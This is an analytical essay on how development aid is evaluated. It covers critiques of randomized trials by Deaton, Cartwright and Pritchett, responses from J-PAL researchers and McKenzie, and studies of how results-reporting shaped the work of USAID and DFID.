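Many guides to evidence rank studies by method and put randomized trials at the top. Deaton calls this "dangerous and unscientific". It is dangerous because a tiny trial with many dropouts counts as evidence, even if its participants were quite different from the people the results are applied to, while a large and careful study without randomization doesn't count. It is unscientific because when two studies disagree, researchers can dismiss the one that wasn't randomized instead of explaining the disagreement.

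Deaton and Cartwright give an extreme medical example. In the 1970s doctors developed a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns with a dangerous lung condition. Working by trial and error from a good understanding of the disease, they cut the death rate from 80 percent to 20 percent. Researchers still felt they had to run a randomized trial, in which one baby got the conventional treatment and died, and 11 got the new one and lived. They then ran a second trial, in which four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died and none of the nine on the machine did.

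A fixed hierarchy of evidence can produce measurability bias even in a funder who wants only to do the most good. Take the earlier choice between programme A, which good trials suggest will prevent 200 deaths, and programme B, an untested ministry reform with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 1,000. Suppose A's trials took place in another country, and there is only an even chance that its support factors exist in this one. If A achieves nothing without them, it will prevent 100 deaths on average, the same as B. A funder who ranks evidence by method may still credit A with 200 and B with none, which favours A more than its better evidence justifies.

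But the same correction applies to B. A reform that worked in one country's health ministry also depends on support factors, and Deaton and Cartwright accept that studies without randomization are just as hard to apply elsewhere. Their argument removes an unearned advantage from tested programmes, but it doesn't make untested ones more promising.

It's also unclear how many funders follow such a hierarchy. Deaton says that economists rarely ignore good evidence altogether, though they often give trials extra weight just because they are trials. His example of a funder comes from one conversation with a senior manager at a large foundation. The manager agreed that some trial results were probably wrong and that few applied widely, but considered trials more rigorous than anything else and thought that was enough.

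Moss, in *More evidence won't save development*, lists questions that randomizing can't answer, including how to industrialize and how to build political coalitions for reform. According to 3ie's *The wrong fight*, Karlan replied that trials make up just 25 percent of published work. Neither this figure nor McKenzie's much lower count for 2015 shows how funders spend their money.

### Checking each causal step

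Deaton and Cartwright want reasons for thinking that a result will carry over, which isn't much help to a minister unless someone can supply them. Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, both of J-PAL, offer a procedure in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017):

1. Set out every causal step on which the programme depends.
2. Check whether the local conditions for those steps hold.
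3. Ask how strong the general evidence is that people will change their behaviour as required.
4. Ask whether a local organisation can deliver the programme well.

In 2013 Rwanda's president asked J-PAL for lessons from trials elsewhere in Africa. One of those trials, in Kenya, tested a programme that showed teenagers a ten-minute video and statistics on how much more common HIV is among older men. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 percent. For the programme to work in Rwanda, girls there would have to be unaware that older men were the riskier partners.

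A two-week survey found that most of the students already knew this. They also greatly overestimated the risk from men of any age. Only 1.7 percent of Rwandan men aged 25 to 29 had HIV, compared with 28 percent in the Kenyan district, but 42 percent of students thought the rate among men in their twenties was above 20 percent. Telling them the true rates might therefore have led to more unprotected sex. J-PAL advised against the programme without running a trial in Rwanda.

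The procedure can also strengthen the case for a programme. Only one rigorous study, the Rajasthan trial, had tested rewards like lentils for vaccinating children. But its result depends on a general tendency for small costs to put people off preventive health care, which more than half a dozen trials in five countries support. Bates and Glennerster use this to answer Pritchett and Justin Sandefur, who advise governments to rely mainly on local evidence even when it is weak. Bates and Glennerster argue that a government needs both local evidence and general findings, because local facts show whether a general finding is likely to apply.

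This is close to what Deaton and Cartwright ask for, and it shows that at least some leading users of trials don't assume a programme that worked in one place will work if copied elsewhere. The fourth step is the weakest. Bates and Glennerster say that if Sierra Leone can't hand out food at vaccination clinics, only the delivery will have failed and the finding about incentives will still stand. That makes sense for a scientist, but it would be little help to Kenya's education ministry, which needed to know whether its own officials could make the contracts work.

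### How much do results really vary?

Vivalt's database of evaluations, AidGrade, lists 29 estimates of how conditional cash transfers, like Mexico's payments to families, affect school attendance. Of these, 25 are positive, which is hardly surprising when the money depends on attendance. But Deaton and Cartwright report that the estimates range from −8 to +38 percentage points, and conclude that it would be hard to calculate a credible cost-effectiveness figure for the next country. Drawing on such findings, the article *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?* suggests that if useful knowledge is mostly local, people have more reason to work on problems and organisations they know well.

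But the raw range of estimates exaggerates how much places differ. In the tutoring example, chance alone spread the estimates from −25 to +35, even though the true effect was 5 for every pupil. The more seriously we take Deaton and Cartwright's warning about chance imbalance, the less we can infer from disagreement between trials in different countries.

Pooling methods try to separate real differences between trials from noise by estimating how much the results would differ even if the programme worked equally well everywhere. The remaining variation is a better guide to how much the place matters. Meager pooled the microcredit trials and found less variation than the raw results suggested, so a donor can be fairly confident that microcredit won't transform the next community either. But microcredit is only one kind of programme, and pooling past trials can't show what happens when a different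 sort of organisation takes over, unless some of the trials included one.

### Trials of tools that keep changing

A result can also go out of date in the place where researchers found it. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) examines the registries where economists announce trials in advance. Studies involving AI are on track to make up one in five new trials in 2026, up from one in thirty less than four years earlier. These AI studies are planned to last 11.3 months on average, and in that time the leading developers release more than three generations of models.

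IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* raises the same concern, that the version tested may be outdated before anyone sees the results. Hanney, who co-wrote that note, is blunter in *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, where he or she expects hundreds of trials to produce useful but very specific findings about old tools, and argues that the big questions about AI need other methods.

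Trial results can still be useful after the AI they tested is out of date. If a maths tutor built on last year's model helped pupils, a better model may well help them more, and findings about whether teachers will use such a tool could outlast the tool. The control group is a harder problem, because people in it can start using AI on their own. Suppose a tutoring app raises scores by 10 points compared with no AI, but pupils in the control group gain 7 points from free chatbots. The trial will show a gain of 3 points. That is the right figure for a ministry deciding whether to buy the app that year, but it greatly understates how much AI helped the pupils, and it may not hold a year later.

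Faster trials would help. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI and Google DeepMind tested an AI learning tool on more than 1,700 secondary school pupils, with support from the education ministry, and found a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in maths after eight weeks. Such support is unusual. According to a note from the Center for Global Development, 10.7 percent of AI trials in the American Economic Association's registry involve a government, compared with 14.1 percent of all trials there. The note recommends adding a third group to trials, which would get a version that a government could afford to run everywhere, perhaps using a cheaper model and managed by the kind of official who would be in charge at that scale.

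## Pritchett on growth and capable states

Lant Pritchett shares many of Deaton and Cartwright's doubts about applying a trial's results elsewhere, but his main complaint is about what economists choose to study. *Randomizing Development* (Pritchett 2019) starts with Bill Gates's promotion of chicken ownership as a way to reduce poverty in Africa. The economist Chris Blattman answered that cash might work better, and that a six-country study of the options was "the best investment we could make to fight world poverty". Pritchett calls both ideas madness, pointing out that South Korea's wealth did not come from its government being good at promoting chickens.

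His argument has three steps:

1. National development accounts for nearly all of the large reductions in poverty.
2. Randomized trials can't study national development.
3. A profession that prizes trials will therefore neglect the research that could do the most good.

Pritchett uses "national development" to mean that a country's economy becomes more productive, its government responds more to what citizens want, its public organizations get better at their jobs, and its people treat each other more equally. A trial needs many units, such as households or clinics, that researchers can assign to one group or the other, but a country has only one central bank and one parliament.

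In *The Debate about RCTs in Development is Over* (2018), Pritchett proposes a quick test of whether something matters for development. It checks whether rich countries do more of it than poor ones and more than they did in the past, whether fast-growing countries do more of it than stagnant ones, and whether a country's progress speeds up when it does more. He applies the test to 20 much-studied interventions, including deworming, bed nets and microfinance, and concludes that most of what trials have studied fails it. But Denmark has few bed nets because it has no malaria, so the test may identify what makes countries rich and still be a poor guide to what saves the most lives per dollar.

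### What median consumption explains

Pritchett uses World Bank data on household consumption to compare countries' poverty rates with their median consumption, which is what the person in the middle of the distribution consumes. The data contain 389 observations, each for one country in one year. A curve based on the median alone explains 98.3 to 98.8 percent of the variation in poverty rates, depending on the poverty line. Almost no country with a median above $5,000 a year has more than 2 percent of its people below $1.90 a day.

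He then uses the curve to compare what different changes would do for a typical country in the poorest quarter.

| Scenario | People below $1.90 a day |
|---|---|
| Typical median consumption | 72.2% |
| Same median, but unusually little poverty for that level | 68.6% |
| Growth 0.2 points a year faster for 20 years | 67.8% |
| Growth 2 points a year faster for 20 years | 35.9% |

"Unusually little" here means one standard deviation better than the curve predicts. Two points of growth is also about one standard deviation of the differences in growth between countries.

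These figures make it hard to believe that a very poor country could end poverty without raising typical incomes. They are much weaker evidence about how well anti-poverty programmes work. The median and the poverty rate come from the same survey, and if the median is below the poverty line, more than half the population must be poor. Pritchett replies that a close fit isn't guaranteed, because a programme could raise incomes at the bottom without changing the median. That is true where 20 percent of people are poor, but where 72 percent are, the person at the median is poor too. A programme that reached most of the poor there would raise the median, and the curve would attribute the improvement to the median. Pritchett's estimate that programmes explain at most 1.2 percent of the variation therefore covers only programmes that don't change the median.

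Small programmes also barely show up in national data. If no poor country has ever spent enough on cash transfers to change its poverty rate, transfers will explain almost none of the variation, even if they would work well on a larger scale. The curve doesn't show what raised the median either. The table gives no costs, so donors can't use it to decide what to fund.

Pritchett finds a similar pattern in the Social Progress Index, which combines 53 indicators of things such as health, schooling, safety and political rights. Across 140 countries, the index has a correlation of 0.967 with a measure of national development that combines income, democracy and government effectiveness. Mozambique scores about 30 out of 100. It would score 36 if it did unusually well for its level of national development, and 56 if it improved by one standard deviation on each of the measure's three elements. This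 supports his view that capable states matter as well as growth, although the correlation is partly due to overlap between the political rights indicators in the index and democracy in the development measure.

### The charity question and the development question

In *Development work versus charity work*, Pritchett praises a trial from Niger and uses it to separate the development question of how people in Niger can become broadly prosperous from the charity question of how an agency with a modest budget can best relieve the effects of Niger's lack of development. In the trial, some households that already received regular cash also got a further grant and psychosocial support, such as training in life skills. They consumed about $1.95 a day per adult, compared with $1.70 for households without the extras. The median household in Vietnam consumed $1.87 a day in 1993 and $7 a day more by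 2018, an increase 28 times the gain in the Niger trial.

Much of that gap arises because the researchers measured the gain in Niger after 18 months, while Vietnam's gain took 25 years. Vietnam added about 28 cents a year on average, which is close to the programme's one-time gain. Growth is so powerful because it can repeat that gain every year for most of the population.

Pritchett's comparison of migration with the graduation approach, which was tested in six countries, is even more lopsided. Writing for the Center for Global Development, he reports that the programme cost $4,545 per household over two years and produced $344 of benefit in the third year. This average leaves out Honduras, where the programme's chickens died. A typical low-skilled worker from the other five countries would earn at least $13,119 more a year in the United States, about 38 times the programme's third-year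 benefit. In *Alleviating Global Poverty* he calls admitting such workers "the least you can do", because rich countries would only have to let people take ordinary jobs.

There is good evidence that migrants gain a lot. Some governments have used lotteries to choose among applicants, which lets economists compare winners with losers, and VoxDev's *Recent work by David McKenzie* reports that winners' gains begin immediately and last at least a decade. But the $13,119 gain, unlike the $344 one, has no known cost to a donor, who can buy a family a cow and some training but can't buy a worker an American visa. To match the graduation programme, a campaign for looser immigration laws would have to get one more worker admitted for about every $173,000 it spent, assuming that both gains last equally long. A campaign may well be able to do that, but we can't tell from the wage gap alone.

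Pritchett accepts that trials can help charities, which have little money, often can't work through governments, and want to know what their own spending achieved. He objects to development agencies behaving the same way. In a 2026 interview, he told Yascha Mounk that many of these agencies had essentially become charities, and that relieving the worst effects of underdevelopment is not a strategy for ending it.

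### Three factors that decide what research is worth

Pritchett judges research by multiplying three quantities:

Value of research = chance of usable knowledge × chance that the knowledge changes what happens × size of the gain if it does

He thinks trials of anti-poverty programmes do badly on all three. He argues that a policy has a chance of changing anything only if it is technically sound, wins political support and is within the ability of the organization that carries it out, and that trials mostly help with the first. He cites an experiment in which researchers sent letters to false addresses around the world. Every country had the same official policy of returning such mail, but the share that came back ranged from none to all of it, so a better policy on paper would have made no difference.

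In a more recent essay, *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, Pritchett guesses, without giving a calculation, that trials have raised what programme money achieves by between 0 and 2 percent. The top of that range would still make trials a bargain, because it is well above the share of aid that major donors have been spending on rigorous evidence.

The case for growth rests mainly on the size of the gain. Pritchett and three co-authors estimated how much more countries produced when their growth sped up than they plausibly would have otherwise. India's accelerations of 1993 and 2002 were together worth about $3.6 trillion. The 2002 acceleration was worth $2,426 per person, and South Korea's in 1962 was worth $15,941 per person. By comparison, if donors spent $1 billion on the graduation programme in Ethiopia and the benefits lasted forever, the gain would be about $17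 per Ethiopian.

Because growth can reduce poverty so much, advice on growth can fail most of the time and still be worthwhile. Suppose economists advise ten very poor countries, and nine ignore the advice or get nothing from it. If the tenth grows two percentage points faster for 20 years, its poverty rate falls by about 36 points, an average of 3.6 points across the ten. The average reduction would be the same if all ten instead achieved unusually low poverty for their level of consumption. The arithmetic is right, but Pritchett assumed the one-in-ten success rate for the sake of argument.

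### Turning the argument into advice for donors

Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020), in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, addressed donors in the effective altruism movement, who were giving mainly to charities whose methods had passed trials. They borrowed Pritchett's example of the Ford Foundation, which helped fund ICRIER, a Delhi think tank that by some accounts prepared the way for India's economic reforms. Pritchett supposed that the foundation gave $36 million and calculated the return under two sets of assumptions.

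| | Favourable | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of an effective think tank | 50% | 10% |
| Increase in the chance of India's reforms if it existed | 10% | 1% |
| Expected gain, from $3.6 trillion of extra output | $180 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Gain per dollar | $5,000 | $100 |

In Hillebrandt and Halstead's model, the favourable case makes the grant 2,918 times as cost-effective as the graduation programme. They also ran a much less generous comparison, using the pessimistic chances and a middling growth episode, Vietnam's from 1989. In place of the graduation programme, it used a malaria charity that they took to be about three times as effective. Growth and malaria prevention then came out similarly cost-effective. If Vietnam's episode was worth $455 billion, as Pritchett estimates, the grant would return about $13 per dollar and the charity about $5.

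So the advantage of growth ranges from thousands of times to almost nothing, depending largely on two probabilities that nobody has measured. Even the pessimistic case may overstate it, because the example starts with a country that succeeded, and foundations have also paid for think tanks in countries that stagnated. When Kremer and his colleagues studied USAID's innovation fund, they avoided this problem by counting the cost of the failures too. Nobody seems to have done the same for growth advice.

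Hillebrandt and Halstead mainly claimed that the movement had paid too little attention to growth, though they also predicted that about four person-years of research would find growth projects substantially better than GiveWell's top charities. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, later spent two years looking into growth. *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim, 2024) says the funder's staff began as sceptics, consulted more than 50 experts and decided to commit at least $30 million over three years. This shows that a cautious funder could find growth projects it thought worth trying, but it doesn't yet show that those projects are better than distributing bed nets.

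### Does anyone know how to raise growth?

Many economists accept the figures linking growth to lower poverty but doubt that research can do much to raise growth. Blattman says the case for growth research rests partly on faith, because it is hard to connect a growth economist's salary to someone's better life 40 years later. Banerjee and Duflo likewise think economists know very little about how to make a country grow.

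Pritchett replies that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia all made evidence-based policy changes to speed up growth, and then grew much faster. He finds it implausible that this was luck every time. He also admits that recommended reforms seemed to fail in Latin America and in parts of the former Soviet bloc. If economists know so little about something so important, he says, they should study it more. But his own test also requires that the research have some chance of success.

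His case is stronger for preventing disasters. Economists can predict collapses rather better than accelerations, and by his estimate Brazil's slowdown from 1980 cost $7.5 trillion. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues give a recent example from Sri Lanka, where output fell by 9.5 percent over 2022 and 2023 and poverty doubled to more than 25 percent. The causes were complex, but one was a ban on importing synthetic fertilizer. Economists probably didn't need new research to see the danger in that, but they did need the government to listen.

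The other weak point is whether funders can influence policy. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and colleagues say that politics and institutions are more likely than ignorance to hold back good economic policy, so paying for advice will not generally work. They look for exceptions, such as a government that already wants to reform. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 so that Arvind Subramanian, formerly chief economic adviser to India's government, could advise the state of Tamil Nadu. The state adopted two of his team's proposals for its energy market, but Open Philanthropy concedes it may never know whether such grants raise growth. Dercon (2026) similarly argues in *Making aid work in the new geopolitical era* that aid works where governments are committed, which may not be where poverty is worst.

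This objection is awkward for Pritchett because he uses it himself against trials. If politics and weak organizations stop governments from using evidence about school programmes, they can also stop them from using evidence about trade or exchange rates. He can only answer that the stakes are large enough to make up for a much smaller chance of success. He also doesn't claim that outsiders have a proven record. In *Development Happened. Did Aid Help?* (2022), he treats the size of aid's contribution to development as an open question.

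### Policies that need no trial

David McKenzie, a World Bank economist who has run many trials, accepts that growth matters far more than most of what trials study. In *If It Needs a Power Calculation, Does It Matter for Poverty Reduction?* (2019), he argues that this doesn't make trials a mistake. A power calculation tells researchers how many people a trial needs to detect an effect of a given size. McKenzie argues that some policies, such as ending very high inflation or moving people to rich countries, have effects so large that case studies and before-and-after comparisons are good enough. With many other policies, a government or a family can't tell whether the policy worked even after trying it, and needs a large sample to find out.

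On this view, the third step of Pritchett's argument doesn't follow from the second. If trials can't study the largest policies but those policies don't need trials, then economists can run trials on smaller questions without leaving the large ones unanswered. McKenzie's view also helps critics, since a funder who rejects a transformative policy because no trial supports it is asking for evidence the policy doesn't need, which is a clear case of measurability bias.

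McKenzie notes in the World Bank's *A successful intervention to boost international migration* that knowing a policy would work is different from knowing how to bring it about. He and two colleagues had tried to help people in the Philippines find work abroad by giving them information, a recruitment website and help with documents. People took more steps towards leaving but were no more likely to leave. Researchers in the Indian state of Mizoram later had more success. They randomly chose half of 392 applicants for training and introductions to hospitality employers in the Persian Gulf. About two and a half years after the study began, 23 percent of that group had lived abroad, compared with 3 percent of the others.

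The help in Mizoram cost about $200 per person and raised average income by about $900 a year, even counting the people who never left. By comparison, the graduation programme spent $4,545 to gain $344. The Mizoram figures are rough, because only 63 percent of applicants answered the final survey and the difference depends on 26 extra migrants. The programme also worked within existing visa rules, so it provides no evidence on how to change them. But the result suggests that Pritchett takes too narrow a view of what can be learned from trials, since one was used to find a way to get some of the gains he cares about most.

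### Whether trials pushed growth aside

Pritchett thinks about 80 percent of development effort should go to national development, and his impression is that donors now do roughly the reverse. He doesn't think trials started this move away from growth. He dates it to the World Bank's adoption of a dollar-a-day poverty line in 1990 and the Millennium Development Goals of 2000, which set low targets, such as every child finishing primary school, that would appeal to Western voters. Only a handful of trials existed by then. On his account, trials became popular because donors had already chosen goals that suited trials. If he is right, running fewer trials wouldn't by itself bring back the growth research.

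Pritchett does accuse the movement, once under way, of drawing money away from growth research. For example, the Moroccan microcredit trial got funding from the International Growth Centre, which Britain's aid department had set up to improve advice on growth. This one grant illustrates his charge but doesn't show how often money was diverted.

The argument continued in 2026. Moss credits trials with improving health and welfare programmes but thinks their dominance has weakened economists' influence on growth policy. Karlan replied in *More evidence won't save development, but it will help the poor* that not everything can or should be randomized, but that some trials now estimate quantities economists can use in broader models, including models of a whole economy. Pritchett had anticipated this reply in 2019, arguing that a trial has to set aside economy-wide effects, so a conclusion about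 the whole economy drawn from one is no more rigorous than a conclusion from any other method. That seems too harsh, because one well-measured quantity can still improve a model, though growth may not depend on that quantity.

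## Counting results inside USAID and DFID

Pritchett says the goals donors chose caused the move away from growth. Andrew Natsios blames the offices that supervise an aid agency, which he calls the counter-bureaucracy in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010). He takes the term from the Georgetown professor William Gormley. These offices include USAID's inspector general, the White House's Office of Management and Budget, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and the congressional committees that oversee aid. In 2006 the State Department added an office to direct foreign assistance.

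The counter-bureaucracy wants USAID to obey the law, keep proper accounts and show quick results in numbers. Federal purchasing rules alone fill 1,977 pages. The State Department's new office started with 400 standard indicators and had 1,100 by 2010. Ken Schofield, who had run USAID's mission in the Philippines, told Natsios that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year in the field. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, White House officials met monthly to ask how fast each agency was spending its money. The fastest way to spend was to hire a large contractor, because involving Afghans in the decisions meant negotiation and delay.

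Natsios's main principle is that the programmes that are "most precisely and easily measured are the least transformational", and that the most transformational are the hardest to measure. By transformational he means work that leaves a country better able to govern itself and provide for its people. USAID can send a charity to vaccinate children and count how many it reaches. If USAID instead trains a health ministry to vaccinate them, success depends on the ministry, and nobody can tell until the aid has stopped whether the change will last.

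Pentagon officials wanted to judge the American school-building programme in Afghanistan by the number of schools built. USAID staff wanted to measure how many children were in school, what share of them were girls, how many textbooks there were, and how many trained teachers were turning up and getting paid. The military built schools quickly, but the education ministry often didn't staff them. Natsios admits that even USAID's measures didn't show whether the children were learning.

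His principle is probably too strong, because some of his own examples of transformational work had measurable results that took years to appear and that an annual review would have missed. In late 2001 USAID's health staff told him that a network of basic clinics in Afghanistan would need at least six or seven years to show results. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 percent, though the clinics may not account for all of the decline. A study of 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes found that they had a significant positive effect on standard indexes of democracy, often several years after the spending.

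### Wilson's four kinds of agency

Natsios borrows his explanation from the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who taught him at Harvard. Wilson classified government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do, which he called outputs, and whether they can observe the results of that work.

| Type of agency | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the outcome? | Example |
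|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Craft | No | Yes | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Coping | No | No | Police department |

Natsios considers USAID's work a mixture of craft and coping. Famine relief is craft, because managers in Washington can't watch the relief team but can see whether the death rate falls. An adviser who spends years discussing legal reform with ministers is doing coping work, because managers can't observe the conversations or, for a long time, any effect.

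From the 1990s, reformers tried to run USAID as a production agency, but this couldn't make the adviser's conversations easier to observe. Staff who had to report numbers could count something related, such as workshops held, or move into work with countable results. Wilson expected measurable work to displace the rest, and economists predict much the same when rewards depend on only some of a person's tasks.

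USAID took measurement further than most agencies because it was politically weak. A 1993 law, the Government Performance and Results Act, required every federal agency to set goals and report its progress. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher suggested absorbing USAID into the State Department, with support from Senator Jesse Helms, a fierce critic of aid. Brian Atwood, then head of USAID, embraced the law to show opponents that aid worked. Researchers at George Mason University later ranked USAID first among 24 agencies for the quality of its performance reports. Atwood was proud of the system but came to think it had gone too far, because inspectors wanted targets every six months and used them against programmes that needed five or ten years.

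USAID had an evaluation office that sent specialists to interview the people its programmes were meant to help. In one review, they asked hundreds of Asian farmers about the farm advisers USAID had funded. Most said the advisers were no use, so the agency ended the programme. Natsios planned to rebuild the office, which had lost staff and money, but his successor, Randall Tobias, abolished it while introducing the new indicators.

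### Did measurement move money into health?

Natsios reports that health spending rose from about 6 percent of the American foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. Governance and the rule of law got 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. He thinks this is mainly because health outcomes are easier to measure and have political appeal.

The HIV epidemic is an alternative explanation. In 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years for the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), meant to treat at least 2 million people and prevent 7 million infections. Two years later he announced $1.2 billion for malaria. Drugs could keep people with HIV alive, and a president with no interest in indicators might still have paid for them. Natsios mentions other causes too. Nobody lobbies for disease, whereas farm groups and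 environmentalists oppose some agricultural aid, and governance programmes threaten powerful people in recipient countries.

Annual figures for health spending excluding HIV and malaria would help to separate these explanations. If that spending had also grown much faster than the rest of the budget, measurability would be a more plausible cause. Natsios gives the health share for only two years, 13 years apart. His governance figures are for a single year, so they can't show that governance lost funding. They also suggest that about half of the governance money went to Iraq and Afghanistan. Results there were very hard to measure, but both countries were important to American foreign policy, so at least in those cases politics mattered more than measurability.

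Scholarships fit Natsios's argument better. USAID granted 17,000 to 18,000 of them in the 1980s to officials and others from poor countries, and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. He attributes the fall to demands for controls and quick outcomes, but he doesn't make clear whether the earlier figure is for one year or the whole decade. If it covers the decade, the annual number fell by more than 40 percent, which is still substantial but a much smaller drop than if the figure is annual.

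There is better evidence that measurement affected how PEPFAR spent its money. Tobias, a former head of the drug company Eli Lilly, ran the programme before he took over USAID. He designed it much the same way in every country and counted each person who came to a clinic for HIV drugs, including many who never returned. Contractors and charities did much of the work, largely bypassing health ministries. South Africa was an exception because its government refused to let the United States pay for the drugs, so the money went into training and building institutions.

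Natsios agreed to run the malaria programme in the same way if the White House would put USAID in charge of it, a decision he now describes as capitulating to the counter-bureaucracy. He still considers PEPFAR a great success as emergency relief, but he worries that local institutions couldn't supply the drugs, which patients need for life, if American money stopped. That is a serious objection to PEPFAR's design, but it doesn't show that the money would have done more good if spent on governance.

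### Buying results at DFID

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) was a separate ministry from 1997 until 2020, when the government merged it into the Foreign Office. *The politics of the results agenda in DFID* (Valters and Whitty, 2017) draws on more than 60 interviews, including with former ministers and senior officials. Under its first minister, Clare Short, the department measured its success mainly by progress towards international poverty targets that it shared with other donors. It often had little data on its own projects. One DFID economist recalled that an internal review found a surprising number of project plans with no numbers in them except page numbers.

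Labour ministers began to demand more figures in 2007. In annual reviews, reviewers now checked whether a project had met that year's targets, rather than whether it was likely to achieve its final outcome. The financial crisis then made aid harder to defend. In 2010 a Conservative-led coalition cut many other budgets but kept the promise to raise aid to 0.7 percent of national income. Its development minister, Andrew Mitchell, who summed up his approach as "you buy results", wanted to show voters what they were getting for the money.

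DFID's country offices had to bid for their budgets by forecasting the results they could deliver. Mitchell imagined the Ethiopian office calling the Rwandan one to ask how it got girls into school for £40 a year when Ethiopia couldn't do it for less than £60. Comparing costs this way could expose waste, but the bidding also gave offices a reason to promise too much. Alan Winters, then DFID's chief economist, told Valters and Whitty that governance and social policy staff felt squeezed out because they couldn't produce hard numbers.

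Mitchell also set up a watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI). In *DFID’s approach to delivering impact* (2015), ICAI reports that the offices had too little time to base their bids on good evidence. In 2011 the Pakistan office had to lower its targets by 18 percent and the Nepal office by 23 percent, because existing programmes took longer to expand than expected.

DFID also published 22 indicators that added up its results around the world, most of them outputs. One was the number of people "supported to have choice and control over their own development". The target was 40 million, and DFID reported 85.8 million by 2014, but it's hard to say what any of these people received. An agency under pressure to count may therefore keep funding governance work but report a nearly meaningless number for it. The nutrition figures had a similar problem, since a child counted as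 "reached" after a single deworming tablet, whether or not the child became better nourished.

For schools, DFID often worked out its share of a government's education budget and claimed the same share of the pupils. Suppose it gave £20 million towards a £1 billion budget for 10 million children. It would claim 2 percent of them, or 200,000. If the government then raised its budget to £1.25 billion, DFID's share would fall to 1.6 percent and its claim to 160,000. ICAI found that DFID had to lower its reported results in the Pakistani province of Punjab for this reason, after the province increased education spending, which was one of DFID's aims.

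DFID defined value for money as getting the most impact from each pound. Staff could rarely put a value on the impact, so they concentrated on costs. That was useful after the 2010 floods in Pakistan, when DFID tracked what its partners paid for supplies and services. For the 2011 floods, it cut its partners from 42 to three, keeping only the most efficient. Elsewhere, partners told ICAI that they felt pressure to spread their help thinly across more people.

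It is less clear whether the results agenda moved money toward work that was easier to measure, because the government also committed 30 percent of aid to fragile states, where results are especially hard to count. The agenda also didn't prevent aid from being useful. ICAI gave one of its top two ratings for impact in 63 percent of its reviews, though there is no comparable figure from before 2010. ICAI also credited a target for women's access to security and justice with making staff take women's needs more seriously.

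DFID corrected some of the excesses itself. In 2014 it replaced more than 200 compliance tasks with 37 rules, hoping to reduce the focus on short-term results. ICAI wanted it to go further and look beyond quantitative indicators in its main results framework, but DFID (2015) accepted this recommendation only in part.

### When tight control hurts projects

Natsios and ICAI mostly describe one agency at a time, so they can't show whether a less closely supervised agency would have done better. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) compares more than 9,000 projects by nine agencies in 140 countries. The agencies included DFID and the World Bank but not USAID.

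Dan Honig argues that an agency that fears the politicians who oversee it will control its field staff more tightly, partly to produce numbers it can report. The staff then can't make much use of what they know about local conditions. This should do the most damage where conditions change quickly. For instance, a project officer who hears early that a minister is about to lose his job can win over the civil servants who will remain, if headquarters allows it.

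To measure autonomy, Honig gave each agency a score from 0 to 1. The score came from surveys of matters such as how predictable its aid was, whether recipients had to buy from the donor's own country, and how far it used their governments' financial systems. An index of state fragility stood in for unpredictability. Leaving out the control variables, his model is roughly:

Project rating = agency's own average + β₁ × fragility + β₂ × (fragility × autonomy)

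A negative β₁ means ratings fall as countries become more fragile, and a positive β₂ means they fall less for agencies with more autonomy. Honig found this pattern. For the least autonomous agency, the predicted rating was more than half a point lower on a six-point scale in a country about as fragile as Nigeria than in one about as fragile as Armenia. For the most autonomous agency, it was about 0.06 points lower.

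The agencies rated their own projects, and some may be more generous than others. Honig therefore includes each agency's average in the model, which compares its projects with each other. But this also removes any real difference in average performance between agencies, so we can't tell from the model whether a tightly controlled agency does better or worse than an autonomous one in Armenia. Honig thinks tight control may well be better in predictable places, or for work where following a fixed procedure gives good results. That is plausible, but this analysis doesn't test it.

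Nine agencies are also a small sample, and they differ in more than autonomy. Agencies that trust their staff might accept overly optimistic reports from fragile countries, where outsiders can't easily check them. The result held when Honig accounted for who rated the projects (project staff, an internal evaluation unit or outsiders), which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. He also found no sign that autonomous agencies chose easier countries or sectors. The autonomy score measures reporting pressure only indirectly. DFID ranked second of the 33 agencies Honig scored and USAID 30th, but the surveys ended in 2010, so DFID's score mostly describes the department before Mitchell's reforms.

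Honig's case studies show more directly how reporting can change a project. In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID both tried to help South African municipalities manage their money and services. USAID's contractors ran training sessions and counted the people who came. Michelle Layte, who led the work towards the end, said they chose indicators that were easier to count but didn't show the impact. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on.

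Honig found very little evidence that USAID's training worked, while people in the municipalities and on DFID's project described some real changes in how officials did their jobs. A resident adviser and a one-day training are different services, so DFID's looser reporting may not explain the whole difference in results. But USAID's need for countable results probably affected which service it chose. USAID later placed some advisers in municipalities too, though it still required them to report things like meetings held and guidelines drafted.

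### Why agencies have to report

Aid recipients can't vote against the government that provides the aid, and the taxpayers who can will probably never see the clinic they paid for. Without reports and audits, both groups depend heavily on the agency's honesty and judgement. Field staff can steal, favour their friends or be wrong. In 2013, for example, the British public learned that a DFID-funded trade programme had made payments to Zimbabwe's government, against British policy.

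Natsios accepts much of this. He regards financial audits and fraud investigations as essential, and objects mainly when auditors judge development work by deadlines and paperwork. His essay is weaker on what should replace the auditors' judgement. A reader replying to Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), a commentary on the essay, pointed out that aid officials always think they are the best people to regulate themselves, and that their record isn't very good. The reader also complained that Natsios calls for different measures of institution-building without saying what they would be. DFID's early project plans contained very few numbers, which suggests that leaving the experts alone has drawbacks too.

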